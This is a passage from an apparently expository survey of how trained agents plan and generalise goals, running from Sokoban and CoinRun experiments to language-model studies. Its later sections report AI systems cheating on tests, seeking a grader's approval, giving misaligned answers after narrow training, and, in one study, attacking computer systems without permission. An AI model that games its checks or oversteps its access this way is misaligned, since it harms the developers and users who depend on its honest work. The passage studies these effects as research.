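An agent could plan with a general transition rule or with a routine that works only on puzzles like those in training. The theorem on general agents can't settle which, since Sokoban moves are often irreversible and the agent has only one objective. Testing the agent on unusual boards is more informative.

Bush and colleagues' agent trained on puzzles with four boxes, but it also formed working plans with five or six. It planned routes for boxes on boards where the agent itself was missing, though these plans sometimes disappeared later. When a new wall blocked its route, it found another in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it used the new route in three examples but did not in two. They suggest that the agent may treat some plans as finished and stop looking for better ones.

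The agent did worse on larger boards. Its original output stage only fits boards of the training size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one. The agent then solved 221 of 486 puzzles that were no larger than the training boards (45%), but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions (13%). The new output stage matched the old one only 77.9% of the time, so some of these failures probably came from the replacement rather than the plan.

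A simpler test used a long zigzag path that required no difficult choices. The agent solved every board up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however long it could compute. The later study found that the signal for a path fades after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 allowed the agent to solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 and versions of another puzzle up to 40 × 40, though a larger increase could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The agent needed no further training, so it had already learned a step that could extend a path across a larger board. It had failed because the signal became too weak, much as TaxiGPT's position signal weakened on long rides.

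The step that extends a path contains part of Sokoban's transition rule, namely that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The agent did not have to learn that boxes behave the same way everywhere on the board, because its designers gave it a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every square. It still had to learn how boxes move in each of the four directions, and it developed a similar set of weights for each.

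This step seems to leave out another part of the rule, that the agent must be able to stand behind the box. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent first planned to push a box up through a corridor, although it could not get below the box. In another, it planned to push a box down but could not get above it. The agent later corrected both plans, so it must represent this condition somewhere, but nobody has traced how.

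The evidence therefore supports the view that the agent learned a partly general rule, which it applies within a routine suited to Sokoban. Working backward from targets is efficient in Sokoban because the targets are visible, but many tasks don't show the agent what a finished solution looks like.

### Why these agents plan

One likely reason is the variety of the puzzles. Pong always has the same opponent, so one cue can work in every game, but no single cue can reliably indicate the right push across 900,000 Sokoban puzzles with different walls, boxes and targets.

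Mistakes also do more harm in Sokoban than in Pong, where an agent that misses a ball can win the next point. A bad push in Sokoban can lose the agent all the remaining reward. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at puzzles that the agent solved only when given time to think. Without that time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Pushing boxes onto targets as soon as possible earns quick points, but training also penalizes it.

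The network also needs enough computation to build a plan. Recurrence helps, since the agent can keep improving a plan from one move to the next, but it doesn't seem to be essential. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. In two of the four examples they show, though, this network had not formed a successful plan by the tenth block. They also studied two recurrent agents. One with a single layer that ran nine times per move solved 84.9% of new puzzles, and one with nine layers that each ran once per move solved 94.2%, so having several different layers may matter more than repeating one.

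These explanations are plausible but untested, because Sokoban and Pong differ in many ways. Variety and serious consequences for mistakes also do not prevent every blind spot, since KataGo had both and still misjudged rings of stones. Experimenters could train the same network on a few hundred puzzles instead of 900,000, or let the player pull boxes as well as push them, and check whether the plan channels still appear.

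## Predicting which goal an agent will pursue in new situations

The Sokoban agents planned towards the outcome their designers wanted, a box on every target. But an agent that knows how boxes move could use the same knowledge to push them anywhere. What an agent has learned about its world determines which outcomes it can bring about in unfamiliar places. It also limits what the agent can aim for, since an agent that can't tell a coin from a wall can't seek out coins.

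### Three outcomes out of distribution

A goal here means an outcome that an agent reliably steers towards from many starting points. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to a target that was always in the same square of a grid. An experimenter then changes the starting point or moves the target. Three things can happen:

- The agent fails. For example, it may have memorised a list of moves that only works from the old starting point.
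- The agent pursues the intended goal and walks to the target wherever it is.
- The agent competently pursues another goal, such as reaching the square where the target used to be. This is goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a competent agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that fails, because it can use all its skill to reach bad outcomes. They propose telling the two apart by comparing two probabilities. The first is how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, averaged over all possible goals. The second is how probable the path would be if the agent were only reacting to the square in front of it, averaged over all such reaction rules. If the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher, they call it goal misgeneralisation.

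In a 20 × 20 grid, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a walk to the target's old square was goal-directed, and a 7% probability that a mostly wandering path was. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first systematic demonstration used the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

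A success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A simple program that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. They suggest that the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. However, the coin may have had some influence on the agents in the original experiment, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed it a little less often than they would have missed an invisible coin.

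An agent trying to go right and an agent trying to reach the wall would behave the same way in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels where their agent could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The 100,000 training levels varied in almost every way, but the coin was always at the end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the position of a piece of cheese over a much larger area before their agent stopped using the cheese's usual corner as a cue.

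An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Langosco and colleagues trained them with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys.

### Whether an agent made of local rules has a goal

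If an agent is a collection of local rules, it may have no stable goal to predict. In a new situation, it could act in any number of ways, depending on which rules happen to apply. The CoinRun agent would then seem to have a goal only because "go right" works in so many levels.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to reach a goal in a small grid, where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent's policy was a decision tree, so the researchers could read it. The tree essentially made the agent follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and it stopped the agent from stepping into lava. Saying that this agent "wants to follow the wall" adds nothing to the description of its rule.

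*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether agents have consistent preferences outside their training conditions. The researchers trained agents to find objects in 8 × 8 mazes, using 12 kinds of object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Twelve agents trained on one object for three million steps, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, for three million steps each. They tested all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

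If an agent's preferences are consistent, one score per object should predict its choices. Brown and Young assume that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that follows an unrelated rule for each pair might instead prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can describe.

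The researchers fitted scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. (This figure leaves out near-ties and covers 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of their mazes.)

These agents therefore had stable preferences, although their training never required them to choose between two rewarding objects. But they could still have been made of local rules, because such rules can have a fixed order of strength, contrary to the original argument's assumption. For example, an agent with a strong tendency to approach crosses and a weaker one to approach red things would also have consistent scores. The experiment also changed only the objects, not the size or layout of the mazes, and the agents typically did not pursue most of the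 objects.

### Which features the agents followed

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the balance depended on the object. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds was influenced more by the colour than by the shape. Of all the shapes and colours, crosses had the most influence and black the least, perhaps because the walls were also black.

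Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite overall pattern. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, 89% of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks, so agents don't always favour shape over colour, even with the same kind of network. The preference seems to depend on how easily the network can detect the particular shape and colour.

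Earlier goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent already trained on red diamonds could find red crosses by following red, so it learned to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

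### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, reproduces these effects without looking inside the agent. It simulates a much simpler learner that has only ten adjustable numbers, *w*, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

*V*(*φ*) = *φ* · *Sw*,

where *φ* is a list of zeros and ones that marks the object's colour and shape. The table *S* determines how quickly the learner picks up each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. It is the same for all agents.

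The simulated learner adjusts *w* to make reaching the training goal more likely, with a small bonus for randomness. The bonus stops the goal's value from growing forever, so the value settles at 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the size of the bonus. Training on goal *g* then changes the value of any other object *x* by

(1/*τ* − old value of *g*) × *K*(*x*, *g*) / *K*(*g*, *g*).

Here *K* measures the similarity of two objects and comes from *S*. In Brown and Young's fitted model, 1/*τ* is 1.43. The similarity of a red cross to itself is 12.57, that of a blue diamond to itself is 8.84, and that of a red cross to a blue diamond is −1.04. If all values start at zero, the method predicts the effect of training on blue diamonds and then red crosses as follows:

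1. Training on blue diamonds raises their value to 1.43. The value of red crosses changes by 1.43 × (−1.04 / 8.84), or −0.17.
2. Training on red crosses raises their value from −0.17 to 1.43, an increase of 1.60.
3. This changes the value of blue diamonds by 1.60 × (−1.04 / 12.57), or −0.13, so it is still 1.30.
4. The method turns values into choices by giving each object a weight of *e*^*V*, and reaching neither object a weight of 1.

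| Training | Red cross | Blue diamond | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 47% | 41% | 11% |

The old goal persists because the second-stage mazes contain no blue diamonds, so the agent never loses reward by valuing them.

The method correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.71% of clear cases, and in 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only the relative preference between the two objects, ignoring episodes in which the agent reached neither. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model. Its average error was almost the same on training histories left out of the fitting, and when they fitted it only to agents trained without unrewarded objects and tested it on agents trained with them. The error was about 22% higher when they fitted it only to agents trained on one goal and tested it on agents trained on two.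 A version that considered only the last training stage was less accurate, scoring 77.28% and 71.69% on the same two measures. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method, so knowing what an agent trained on was much more useful than knowing the order of its training.

The main limitation is that someone must choose the features in advance. A model based on colour and shape could not have predicted that the CoinRun agent would go right, because it has no feature for direction. Fitting the model's 57 parameters also requires test results from many similar agents. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their formula assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

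### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Researchers can also try to prevent goal misgeneralisation by changing the training conditions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in a corner, so going to the corner is a good substitute for looking for the cheese. In the rest, which they call distinguishing levels, the two goals require different behaviour.

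If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still earn about 99% of the best possible average reward. Training that stops within 1% of that best may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. In minimax regret training, a second process looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to reduce its regret on those. If reward runs from 0 to 1, ignoring the cheese barely lowers the average reward but gives a regret of up to 1 on a distinguishing level. An agent whose worst regret is close to the lowest possible therefore can't ignore the cheese. The researchers prove that such an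 agent will perform almost as well as possible on any mix of the levels available in training, even a mix made up almost entirely of distinguishing levels.

Practical versions approximate this. They keep a collection of levels, estimate the agent's regret on each, and train on those with the highest estimates. In three grid games, agents given ordinary training generalised correctly only when at least about 1% to 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced method, which also edited levels and used the exact regret, was robust at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

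Computing the exact regret requires a program that can already solve each level. A more practical method estimates the best possible reward from the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. This worked badly in a game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret there was too low. With these estimates, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

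Regret-based training also needs levels that distinguish between possible goals, or a way to create them, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues instead had their system generate two possible goals for CoinRun and asked a person to pick the right one from two pictures. After further training without reward from the game, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both goals without asking.

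### Why a perfect world model leaves the goal open

Better knowledge of the environment does not determine which goal an agent will pursue in new situations. Suppose an agent is trained in a corridor of ten squares, with a coin always on square 10. If it has a perfect model of the transition rule, it knows that the action "right" moves it one square to the right. From every earlier square, that action brings it closer to both the coin and the end of the corridor.

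If the coin is now on square 4 and the agent is on square 6, the model correctly predicts that two steps left lead to the coin and four steps right lead to the end. Even a perfect model, which would help the agent reach either place, wouldn't determine which one the agent should prefer, because the transition rule describes what actions do and not which results are good.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. If the goals require very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.

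This extends Richens and Everitt's result about adaptable agents and causal models, which took the agent's goal as given.

Friedl and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely. Their result assumes that nothing else about training favours one goal over the other, whereas real networks are biased towards some goals. Brown and Young's results suggest that experimenters can measure and partly predict these biases. When training is ambiguous, the reward alone doesn't determine the goal, but the network's inductive bias and earlier training may still make the goal predictable.

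### What narrow training does to language models

Language models also pick up broad tendencies from narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the best-known case, which researchers reported in 2025. After further training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, a model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the broader change depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

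As in the maze experiments, similarity helps predict where the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the original model's representations of the training examples with its representations of the test questions. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more harmful the answers tended to be after training. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

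Researchers disagree about what this means. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the idea that the model takes on an evil persona, and finds no single direction of misalignment that works across different trained models. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions shared by four unrelated kinds of training. Removing them from the model's activity throughout training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untrained model raised it to as much as 45.4%. These interventions are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation with distance is. The two findings may be compatible, since different kinds of training could use the same directions in different proportions.

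The size of the effect is less certain than the early reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had found that a little further training could quickly reverse the misalignment, but this apparent recovery mostly vanished when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight models and 13 datasets, found that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways, so predicting the rate is not enough to predict which goal a model will pursue.

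### When training rewards cheating

Language models can also learn to cheat when trained by reward, such as by writing code that passes the tests without doing the task. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments that they knew allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat there, and to get the answers in new simulated tasks, it also attacked computer systems it had no permission to enter. The version from before this training never made such attacks. Because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, the result shows what rewarded cheating can lead to, but not how often this happens in normal training.

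Other teams have found weaker or less consistent effects. In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, Golechha, Black and Bloom replicated an earlier Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and found that cheating led to some wider misbehaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes training by reward alone in which cheating did not lead to severe misbehaviour.

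In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), cheating did increase misalignment across several training runs. The increase was smaller when the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. As with the security course, the same behaviour spread less when the training examples made it look legitimate.

### Habits and the goal of pleasing a grader

A model that cheats may be following a local rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, or it may have the more general goal of doing whatever its grader, the system that scores its work, will reward. Both lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards skipping tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about the grader.

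They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite, while the other read the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it.

If the rates are 80% and 20%, the gap is 60 points and the model follows the grader. If the rates are reversed, the gap is −60 and the model follows the developer. A model that uses the style out of habit has a gap near zero.

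The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught the model to cheat. A late version of o3 also behaved much more honestly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The method seems to measure the right thing, since when researchers trained models to please the user, the grader or the developer, it usually identified which one.

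Some failures of language models may involve no consistent goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance):

error = bias² + variance.

They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If a model's code always fails a test, its incoherence is 0. If it passes nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. In all the leading models they tested, incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were often equally coherent or less coherent.

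Hägele and colleagues predict that future systems will be more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently, which goes further than their evidence. A model answering a hard physics question may give a different wrong answer each time while its goal stays the same. Most of their tasks also had no rival goal to pursue, unlike CoinRun or the tests of the grader gap. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025 or earlier. Their result does show that knowing a model's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do on a long task.

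### Predictions from training history

A developer can use an agent's training history to identify goals it might have learned. If the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the developer can predict before any test that the agent may ignore a coin elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to Pong, where the opponent's paddle always followed the ball. With results from similar agents, the developer can also estimate which of the possible goals the agent will favour, as Brown and Young did.

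A language model's training history supports rougher predictions of its behaviour. Training that rewards cheating makes misbehaviour on related tasks more likely, while presenting the cheating as acceptable makes that misbehaviour less likely. Nobody has a method that predicts a language model's preferences from its full training history as well as latent policy gradients do for maze agents.

### Predictions from internal evidence

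Internal evidence can help researchers predict how an agent will behave in a new situation. The decision tree that followed walls is the clearest case, since anyone who reads it can tell what the agent will do when the goal moves. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a language model's internal activity from before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

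But researchers can easily look for the goal in the wrong part of the agent. In the CoinRun agent, one component chose actions and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who read the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it walked through the wall whenever it could. As with the map inside TaxiGPT, researchers who find a representation of a goal also need to show that it controls behaviour in the conditions they care about.

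### Predictions from behavioural tests

Behavioural tests can distinguish between goals that someone has thought of, as long as the goals conflict in the test. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", and making the wall passable separates "go right" from "go to the wall". The results are most reliable for situations like those in the test, and small changes can matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of AI agents working alone cheated on a programming task with a faulty test. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

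Tests can also miss a goal that shows only when a particular cue is present. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader or no way to score highly by misbehaving. A developer who ran only those tests would have wrongly predicted that the model was safe to use for other tasks.

A model whose goal is its grader's approval is also hard to predict when there is no grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the grader's approval is then undefined, so this goal no longer ties the model's behaviour to what its developers want. Its behaviour then depends on the other goals and habits it has learned, which tests with a grader present may never have revealed.
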